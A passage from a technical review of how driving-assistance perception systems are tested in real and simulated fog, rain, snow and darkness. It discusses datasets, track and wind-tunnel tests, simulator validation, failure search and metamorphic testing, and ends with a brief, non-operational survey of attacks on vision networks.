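Scores under Filter A have a correlation of 1 with scores in real fog, so they rank the networks correctly, but they greatly understate how much the fog harms performance. Filter B gives the right average score, 45, but ranks the networks in reverse order.

A team could safely use Filter A to choose between networks, but not to decide how thick the fog may get before the system must hand control back to the driver. Using it for that decision would lead the team to allow the system to run in fog it can't handle. Even a strong correlation between artificial and real scores doesn't help with that decision, because adding 20 points to every artificial score would leave the correlation unchanged.

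### The same streets in clear and bad weather

In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a collection of images that meets most of the conditions for a fair test. They drove around Switzerland in fog, in rain, in snow and at night, then drove each route again in clear daylight. They used satellite positions to match each image from the first drives with a clear daylight image from nearly the same spot. The collection has 4,006 of these pairs, about 1,000 for each condition.

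Annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours labelling the pixels of each bad-weather image. They first labelled what they could make out, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in the rest, so they could label a patch of snow "road". Labels for artificial weather also come from a clear original. In both cases, a network is penalised for failing to recognise things that a person couldn't make out in the bad-weather image.

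Some pairs differ by more than the weather, because the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also kept only stretches where the bad weather was intense, so the results apply to severe weather. They sorted the images by condition rather than by measured visibility or rainfall, so a tester can't easily tell which strength of filter to compare the results with.

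Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv2, a network that labels every pixel in an image, on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images from clear days. It scored 65.1 per cent on Cityscapes and 38.0 per cent on ACDC's bad-weather images, a drop of 27.1 points. But it scored only 51.7 per cent on ACDC's clear images, so about half the drop came from the new camera and streets, leaving 13.7 points that the weather could explain.

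The order of the networks also changed with the condition. These are the scores, in per cent, of five networks that learned only from Cityscapes:

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |

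DeepLabv2 was the worst of the five networks in fog and the best at night, so no single ranking for "bad weather" is right for both conditions. A carmaker shouldn't use a test with artificial fog to choose a network for night driving.

Training also changed the networks' ranking. HRNet had a lower overall score in bad weather than RefineNet, DeepLabv3+ or DeepLabv2 when all four had learned only from clear images. After all four were trained on ACDC's bad-weather images, HRNet had the highest score, 75.0 per cent. A ranking made before such training may therefore be useless for choosing which network to train.

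ACDC has also been used to test whether training on artificial fog helps in real fog. A network called SFSU, trained on Cityscapes images with artificial fog added, scored 45.6 per cent in real fog, slightly less than the 46.4 scored by RefineNet, which was trained on the clear originals. CMAda, whose training images included real fog from Zurich as well as artificial fog, scored 51.2. The training methods differed in other ways too, so the real images may not explain the whole gain.

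Object detectors gave a similar result. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted detectors to real fog using methods whose settings other researchers had chosen for artificial fog. One method, DA-Faster, lowered average precision from 19.7 to 17.3 per cent, and another, MIC, raised it to 24.8. Because success in artificial fog did not guarantee success in real fog, Zhao and colleagues' large gains in lane detection, which they measured on artificial weather, may not carry over to real roads.

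### How well artificial weather ranks models

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used ACDC to test the standard image filters directly. They scored many pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes, both on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at the middle strength, level 3, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

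The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the artificial test picks the better of two networks. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation, assumes that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

| Artificial images | Real images | Correlation | Chance of picking the better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC's bad weather | 0.759 | 77% |
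| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real bad weather when comparing models, though not for every type of weather, and that researchers don't need to collect real images. The first conclusion is reasonable for a rough ranking over all conditions. The second goes too far, because someone using the matching artificial corruption to pick the best network for fog or darkness would do little better than choosing at random.

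The correlation for night may be weak, at 0.270, because the standard brightness filter lightens images instead of darkening them and adds no noise, blur or headlights. This result is therefore poor evidence against a careful simulation of darkness. The standard fog filter is also unrealistic because it ignores distance, so fog calculated from a good depth map might predict real performance better.

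Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the two may change images in moderately similar ways, since the frost filter lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the scene. Performance under frost may instead reflect how well a network handles partly hidden objects in general. The snow filter imitates falling flakes, but much of the difficulty in ACDC's snow images comes from snow on the ground, which makes the road and pavement look alike. The filter still ranked the networks well, but because it doesn't reproduce this problem, it would be a poor tool for finding where a network will make mistakes.

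Some of the overall correlation could come from the general quality of the networks. A network that labels clear images well will tend to score higher in any test, even if the artificial corruption has nothing to do with weather. A partial correlation removes this influence:

r(partial) = (r(as) − r(ac) · r(sc)) / √((1 − r(ac)²)(1 − r(sc)²))

Here *a* is the score in artificial weather, *s* the score in real bad weather and *c* the score on clear images. If *a* and *s* each had a correlation of 0.85 with *c*, the correlation between them would fall from 0.759 to 0.13 after controlling for *c*. The artificial test would add almost nothing to an ordinary test on clear images.

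The figure of 0.85 is an assumption, and the result for brightness suggests the true value may be lower, at least at night. Brightening often has little effect on pixel labelling, and in Lambertenghi and colleagues' test it left SegFormer's score unchanged. A network's score on brightened images is therefore probably close to its clear-weather score, which predicted its score at night poorly. Researchers could settle this by comparing how many points each network loses instead of its final score.

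The study also adds artificial weather to Cityscapes images but takes real weather from ACDC, which used a different camera on different roads. The change of camera and roads alone lowered DeepLabv2's score by 13.4 points. A better test would apply the filters to ACDC's clear images and compare the results with ACDC's bad-weather images of the same places. This is now possible because Sakaridis and colleagues have labelled 1,503 of the clear images.

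*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison in almost the same words and reaches the same conclusion, so it isn't independent evidence. Neither paper tests whether artificial weather lowers performance by the same amount as real weather.

### Water on the windscreens of real cars

Perception-only tests can also use real cars. For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American Automobile Association sprayed water on the windscreens of four 2020 models as they drove on dry asphalt on a closed course. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the water didn't reach the road or the tyres, so the spray affected the view through the windscreen without changing the grip.

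The nozzle delivered one litre a minute across the whole windscreen, which is 60 millimetres of water an hour if the windscreen has an area of one square metre. A moving car drives into the rain, so less intense natural rain would put the same amount of water on the glass. If the windscreen slopes at 30 degrees to the horizontal and the drops fall at 7 metres per second, the spray corresponds to roughly 36 millimetres of rain an hour at 25 mph and 26 at 45 mph. This estimate ignores the air that carries some drops over the car, but it suggests that the spray was comparable to heavy natural rain.

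The spray left out other effects of rain, with no drops in the air between the car and its target, no reflections from a wet road, and no water aimed at the radar. The wipers were on during the sprayed runs and may have contributed to the errors. In *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022), an AAA engineer says a passing wiper can make a car lose track of lane markers by briefly blocking the camera. Runs with the wipers on and a dry windscreen would separate the effect of the wipers from that of the spray.

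In the lane-keeping test, each car made four sprayed runs at 45 mph (72 km/h) along an almost straight lane. The cars crossed a lane marker in 11 of the 16 runs, or 69 per cent. The Volkswagen Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs and the Toyota RAV4 in two. The Buick Enclave wandered from side to side more than it had with a dry windscreen. The Hyundai Santa Fe kept further to the left at first, then followed much the same path as before.

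AAA's summary gives no matching percentage for the dry runs, and the RAV4 also left the lane in one of them. The 69 per cent therefore measures how often lane keeping failed under the spray, but not how many of those failures the water caused.

For the braking test, the cars approached a soft target that resembled a stationary hatchback. AAA left out the Tiguan because its emergency braking uses only radar. The table shows the number of collisions.

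| Car | 25 mph, dry glass | 25 mph, sprayed | 35 mph, dry glass | 35 mph, sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

At 35 mph (56 km/h), the cars hit the target in 33 per cent of the sprayed runs and 17 per cent of the dry ones. Grant reports only the first figure, which makes the spray look more harmful than it was. With 12 runs in each group, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about a third of the time. AAA also gives a collision rate of 17 per cent for the sprayed runs at 25 mph, but that figure includes two runs cancelled to protect the RAV4. Two of the ten runs that took place ended in a collision, a rate of 20 per cent.

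The results for individual cars are clearer than the averages. The RAV4 hit the target in five of its six sprayed runs and none of its eight dry ones, a difference that chance would produce only about three times in a thousand. The spray made no obvious difference to collisions in the other two cars. The effect depended heavily on the car, so any general statement about what rain does to "camera-based cars" would be misleading.

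The RAV4's measurements also show that late detection wasn't the main problem. At 25 mph, it warned of the target at an average distance of 78 feet with spray and 76 without. In one sprayed run it began to brake at 58 feet, the same as in the dry runs, yet hit the target at 11.7 mph. In a run at 35 mph, it also began to brake at the usual distance but hit the target at 22.1 mph. In both runs the car slowed too little after it started to brake, and a slippery road can't be the reason. The camera may have lost the target partway through the stop. A test on separate images that recorded only the first detection would have missed this failure.

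According to Grant, no car warned its driver that the spray had affected its systems. A dirty windscreen caused less trouble than the spray. AAA stamped a mixture of insects and dirt onto the glass around the cameras, and no car hit the target at either speed. The Buick had hit it twice with clean, dry glass. Dirt is unlikely to have improved its view, so this is another sign that small differences in the number of collisions may be due to chance.

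A real wet road would probably have made the braking results worse. In the dry runs at 35 mph, the RAV4 began to brake at 77 feet and stopped an average of 7 inches from the target. Stopping in that distance requires an average deceleration of 5.3 m/s² and therefore a friction coefficient of at least 0.54. If the car had begun braking at the same point on a road with a coefficient of 0.4, it would have hit the target at about 17 mph or more, even with a perfect view.

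AAA didn't add artificial rain to the cameras' images, so its tests can't show whether artificial rain would have predicted the results. In the Passat experiment, artificial raindrops never made the car fail, but that car had a different network and task from the cars AAA tested. A direct comparison would require spraying a car's windscreen in some runs and adding artificial drops to the same car's live images in others.

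### Test tracks, chambers and wind tunnels

The U.S. Department of Transportation tested its five driver-assistance models on a track in Ohio, in spring weather in March 2018 and in winter weather in January 2019. Some of the weather was artificial. A wet road seldom stopped the cars from detecting lane lines, and in the vast majority of runs they steered back into the lane. AAA's cars did much worse with water on the windscreen. This tentatively suggests that water on the glass may be a greater problem for lane detection than water on the road, but the two tests used different cars.

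Falling rain caused opposite errors. Some cars detected the rain as an object and braked, sometimes very hard. Others failed to detect the vehicle in front and sped up. Both groups usually recovered soon afterwards. Their distance errors could average close to zero, even though each error was dangerous.

Ice on the sensors kept every car's systems from working properly. Light falling snow caused no trouble, but one car couldn't detect a lane line under even a very small amount of snow. An artificial snow test that only draws falling flakes would have missed this more serious problem. Systems with both radar and cameras failed less consistently in rain and ice than the camera-only system did.

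Track tests in natural weather are hard to repeat. Chambers and wind tunnels give more control. In a fog chamber, engineers can measure the density of the fog and set a simulator to the same value. But a chamber may be only 30 metres long, and a car at 30 mph may need to detect a vehicle 60 metres away.

Thicker fog can partly make up for this. In the standard fog equation, contrast depends on density multiplied by distance, so a vehicle 30 metres away has the same contrast as one 60 metres away in fog half as dense. But the nearer vehicle looks twice as tall in the image. A detector may recognise it because of its size, and the chamber test would then make the system look better than it is.

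In a wind tunnel, air carries drops towards a stationary car at driving speed, so they strike and run across the windscreen more as they would on the road. *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation* (2024) used this method to study driver-assistance cameras in simulated rain. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Grant that it combines chamber and wind-tunnel tests with road driving and with simulations of how degraded sensors affect its perception software. Combining tests can cover some of the gaps that each type leaves.

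### Checking a virtual camera

Engineers can check artificial weather before using it to predict performance. Annex F of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework, added in 2021 and classed as reference material, gives guidelines for this. It separates common requirements for a virtual environment from requirements for reproducing particular disturbances, and sets out ways to check both for each type of sensor.

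An invented example shows why a camera needs both kinds of check. Suppose engineers photograph a dark panel against a bright background in clear air and in real fog, then build the same scene in a simulator. The camera's exposure is fixed, and its pixel values are proportional to light. The table shows the difference in brightness between the panel and its background.

| Scene | Real camera | Virtual camera |
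|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100 | 80 |
| Fog, panel at 20 m | 30 | 30 |
| Fog, panel at 40 m | 9 | 11 |
| Fog, panel at 60 m | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The simulation has two errors. The virtual camera records too little contrast in clear air, and the virtual fog is too thin. These errors cancel at 20 metres, so comparing only the foggy images at that distance would not reveal them. At 20 metres, 30 per cent of the clear-air contrast remains in the real fog, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres. In the virtual fog, 37.5 per cent remains, which corresponds to about 61 metres.

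The errors matter at longer distances. If the software needs a difference of at least 5 to recognise the panel, it will recognise it at about 50 metres in the real fog and 57 metres in the virtual fog, which gives the simulated car an extra half-second to brake at 30 mph. To correct this, the engineers should first adjust the virtual camera until it matches in clear air, then adjust the density of the fog. If they changed only the fog, they could match the real images at one distance but not at every distance.

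The engineers should also run the same detector on real and virtual recordings, because it may behave differently even when the brightness matches. Suppose it first recognises a car at an average of 42 metres in ten real runs and 39 metres in ten virtual ones, with a standard deviation of 3 metres in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 metres, so the 3-metre gap is probably real. A car travelling at 30 mph covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds. Whether the gap is small enough depends on the purpose of the test.

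The engineers should choose the acceptable gap before they see the results, when they are not tempted to accept whatever gap the simulator produces. Annex G of the same framework, which covers simulation tools for UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, pairs its validation method with acceptance criteria. The final check should also use weather that the engineers did not use to tune the simulator. If they tuned it in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, they can use it to predict the detection distance at a visibility of 100 metres, then measure that distance in real fog of that visibility.

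## Whether to test typical weather or search for the worst case

Even when a virtual camera matches the real one exactly, engineers have to decide which weather to simulate. Some engineers sample weather conditions in proportion to how often they occur, to estimate how often the system will fail on real roads. Others search for weather and sun settings that make the system fail, however rare those conditions are, so that they can fix the failures.

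### One rare sun angle

An invented example shows what each side can miss. Suppose a car meets stationary vehicles in three conditions.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Failures per million encounters | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 39% |
| Rain | 9% | 5 in 10,000 | 45 | 19% |
| One sun angle | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 100 | 42% |

A tester who samples 1,000 encounters at random has a 37 per cent chance of never meeting that sun angle, and only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure there. Raising the chance of seeing a failure to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 random encounters, or 29 runs with the sun fixed at that angle.

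A tester who searches for failures may find the angle quickly but won't learn how often it occurs. If it occurred once in a million encounters instead of once in a thousand, it would cause less than 0.1 per cent of the failures, and the engineers would do better to work on rain.

The two approaches fit together. Testers can use a search to find dangerous conditions, repeat runs in each one to measure its failure rate, and then weight the rates by how often the conditions occur:

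risk = Σ p(w) · f(w)

Here *p*(w) is the share of encounters in weather *w* and *f*(w) is the failure rate in that weather. In the example, the risk is about 2.4 failures in 10,000 encounters. The estimate depends heavily on the weather records. If the sun angle is twice as common as the engineers think, the true risk is about 42 per cent higher than their estimate.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* calls rain a "high-exposure and high-risk" condition, meaning both common and dangerous. Both properties affect how many failures a condition causes. In the example, rain has five times the failure rate of clear weather, but clear weather causes twice as many failures because it is ten times as common.

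Developers sometimes choose conditions only by how common they are. *SCOPE* (2024), a set of simulated camera and laser-scanner data, includes rain and fog at three strengths each but no fog at night, because its developers considered that combination less likely. This is sensible for a data set meant to represent ordinary driving. But a condition that is 100 times rarer than clear weather causes as many failures if its failure rate is 100 times higher. Vassilev and colleagues found that detection was least stable in dense fog and darkness.

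### Searching the weather settings

Trying every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. *EpiTESTER* (2023) varies ten settings, including a pedestrian's position and speed, another vehicle's behaviour, the sun's height and fog density. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10 billion runs. The tool builds on genetic algorithms, which keep the scenes that came closest to failure and recombine their settings to make new ones.

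EpiTESTER uses the simulator's full ranges, from midnight to an overhead sun and from clear air to fog in which nothing is visible. Real conditions are more limited. For instance, Beck and colleagues tested sun angles up to 90 degrees, but in Tennessee the sun never climbs above about 78.

A search without limits tends to produce extreme conditions. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program learned by trial and error to change the weather, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around Baidu's Apollo software. It earned a higher reward as the time to collision fell. In one scene, it set the fog to 100 per cent, and Apollo could no longer read the traffic light. A human driver probably couldn't have read it either. Such a scene is useful for checking whether the car stops safely when it can't see, but is little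 use for measuring how well the software reads traffic lights.

A search can also cause crashes through changes that never happen on a road. *DeepQTest* (2023) replayed scenes from an earlier search tool, DeepCollision, and found crashes that followed an instant change from day to night or from sunshine to fog. Its own tool uses real weather data and found realistic collisions faster on all four test roads.

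The limit on how fast conditions may change in a test should depend on what causes the change, because some real changes are sudden. When a car enters a tunnel, for example, it loses most of the light around it within a second or so. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests vision-language models for driving, imitates tunnels and glare by multiplying the brightness of its images by 0.4 or 1.6.

Limits on severity need physical units. *Lost in Fog* equates a fog setting of 0.3 with a visibility of about 500 metres and a setting of 0.7 with about 100 metres. By the standard fog equation, if 0.3 gives 500 metres, 0.7 should give about 214 metres. A tester who looked up how often visibility drops to 100 metres would then assign the wrong frequency to results at the 0.7 setting.

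### Finding errors without labels

A search can produce far more images than people have time to label. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by comparing a system's outputs for related inputs. The tester changes only the weather in an image and checks that the steering or lane output stays nearly the same, since the road hasn't moved. *MarMot* (2023) warns that passing such a check doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. For example, a network that always steered straight ahead would pass every time.

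An early and influential example came from Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*. They tested three networks that had done well in a steering contest run by Udacity, an online school. To make new test images, they added rain and fog to recorded ones, changed the brightness and contrast, and blurred, shifted or rotated the picture. Demanding identical steering would have caused many false alarms, so they accepted a result if

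(θ(label) − θ(changed))² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ(label) is the steering angle in the human label, θ(changed) is the network's angle on the altered image, MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. This version of the rule needs labels for the original images but no new ones for the altered images. For the network called Chauffeur, which has an MSE of 0.06, the rule with λ set to 5 allows an error of about 14 degrees in a car whose maximum steering angle is 25 degrees.

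At that tolerance, the team counted 6,339 errors and judged 130 of them to be false alarms when they checked by hand. These are the errors in rain and fog:

| Network | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 650 | 201 |
| Epoch | 64 | 135 |
| Rambo | 27 | 4,112 |
| Total | 741 | 4,448 |

In total, fog caused six times as many errors as rain, but Rambo alone accounts for 92 per cent of the fog errors, and Chauffeur made more errors in rain than in fog. The ratio of fog errors to rain errors also depends on the tolerance, λ. It was 1.5 with λ at 1 and 44 with λ at 10.

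For simple changes such as brightness, Tian and colleagues counted errors only when the change barely affected the network's average error. They wanted to leave out changes, such as large rotations, that may alter the correct steering. But the filter also removes any brightness change strong enough to make the network fail on most images, and a search for the worst case should find those changes.

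The team also searched for combinations of changes that activated additional neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Starting from 100 images, the search raised the share of activated neurons in Chauffeur's image network from 46 to 88 per cent. Across the three networks, it produced 820 of the errors. The team used it to find unfamiliar behaviour inside the network, which may or may not lead to bad steering.

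Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's fog looked like scrambled smoke and its rain like a group of lines, so an error might come from the picture rather than the network. They trained a generative model on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain and used it to redraw Udacity's recordings. They counted the images on which a network's steering changed by more than a set angle, which required no labels.

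| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman was by far the steadiest network in snow, although both others had ranked above it in the contest, according to the paper. Evidently, a network that steered well on clear images didn't necessarily steer steadily in bad weather.

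In artificial rain, every image that changed Autumn's steering by more than 10 degrees changed it by more than 40. This looks more like one failure repeated 5,279 times than thousands of separate mistakes. Autumn works from the apparent motion between images, but the generative model redraws each image independently, so flicker in the rain may have disrupted the network more than the rain itself. A tester could check this by using artificial rain that stays consistent from one image to the next.

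### When the output ought to change

Weather doesn't move the road or the car ahead, so a test can require the system to output the same lane positions and distances. But a careful system slows down in fog, and a test that required the same speed would count this as an error. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) therefore includes rules that the car should slow down at night and in rain, alongside rules that its steering should stay the same after other changes, such as a change in an obstacle's size.

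The same problem affects tests of planned paths. Suppose a car plans to steer along the same line in fog as in clear weather, but at 40 km/h instead of 50. After three seconds, the two planned positions are more than 8 metres apart. Testers should therefore compare the shape of the path separately from the speed.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into tests. Each test specifies a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response, such as slowing down when it snows. Image-editing and video models then make the change in a recorded drive. More than half of the tests were invalid, mostly because the edited picture didn't show the intended change. Six driving networks broke the rules in 9 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the country.

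The team also asked 15 licensed drivers whether the networks' responses in 118 cases were reasonable. The drivers' judgments matched the rules in 66.2 per cent of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement, given how often the drivers objected and how often a response broke a rule. The drivers considered about a third of the rule-breaking cases acceptable. In one of these, a network kept its speed after the team added snow. The drivers thought the conditions safe enough, but Liang and colleagues maintain that a car should slow down in snow.

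Either side could be right, depending on how fast the car was already going. A better rule would set a safe speed instead of always requiring a lower one. For example, suppose a car can detect an obstacle at 45 metres in snow, takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 3 m/s². It can stop in time from 54 km/h. A car already below that speed doesn't need to slow down. A car travelling at 70 km/h could satisfy a rule that only requires slowing down by dropping to 65, but it would still be going too fast to stop in time.

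### Weather and deliberate attacks

Engineers can weight natural weather conditions by how often they occur because nobody chooses them to make the car crash. An attacker would choose the worst case every time. An attacker who could reproduce the image from the rare sun angle in the first example whenever the car approached would raise the failure rate from about 2.4 to 1,000 per 10,000 encounters.

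An opponent who can tamper with a digital image also has more options than a weather search, because they can adjust each pixel separately while the search varies only a handful of settings. A network that copes with all natural fog may still fail on a clear image with tiny, carefully chosen changes. A good score on a weather test therefore doesn't show that the system can resist an attack, though a failure is relevant to security because an opponent can wait for those conditions or imitate them.

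Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested weather and attacks together in *RESBev*. RESBev is an add-on for networks that combine several camera views into a map of the surroundings as seen from above. It predicts the network's internal version of the current map from the previous one and the car's motion, and uses this prediction to pick out the reliable parts of the current images. The team trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack, then tested it on disturbances not used in training: snow, darkness, failed cameras, noise and a third kind of attack. The table shows the percentage overlap between the predicted and true areas of vehicles, averaged over the new disturbances.

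| Network | Clean images | Disturbed | Disturbed, with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 16.0 | 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 14.0 | 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

RESBev worked about as well on these disturbances as on those it had trained on. The performance it restored varied by network. LSS recovered most of its clean score, while SimpleBEV remained more than 22 points below its clean score.

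With RESBev, SimpleBEV scored 33.7 in the weakest snow and 33.8 in the strongest, which suggests that the map came mainly from the prediction rather than the current images. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction can't include a car that suddenly drives into the scene. A separate score for vehicles that first appear during the disturbance would show how serious this problem is. Those vehicles may matter most for braking.

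The networks also look surprisingly fragile without RESBev. Dimming the images by 15 per cent lowered LSS's score from 33.0 to 11.8. If something in the test set-up made LSS unusually sensitive, the table overstates how much RESBev helps.

Fog lowered LSS's score to an average of 9.9. One of the attacks lowered it to 9.2 without changing any pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. A tester who judged severity by how bad an image looks would have expected this attack to cause no trouble. The paper reports no attack designed to exploit RESBev's reliance on earlier images, so it is uncertain how well the add-on would resist an attacker who knows about it.

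Image tampering is only one of the dangers a driving system faces. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, review attacks on a vision system's data, model and inputs. They list unexpected weather changes separately, among road events such as breakdowns and crossing pedestrians.

Of the eight types of attack compared, evasion is the closest to bad weather, because it alters what the sensors receive so that the network makes a mistake. Researchers have misled networks without digital tampering, using projected light, printed patterns and patches that look like dirt on the road. Natural shadows already mislead lane detectors, and an attacker could choose where a shadow falls.

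Other attacks in the review involve no unusual images while the car is driving. An attacker might corrupt the training data, copy the model or steal private information from it. Weather tests aren't designed to detect these attacks. A network trained on corrupted data could pass every weather test if the attacker had set it up to fail only when a particular sign appears.
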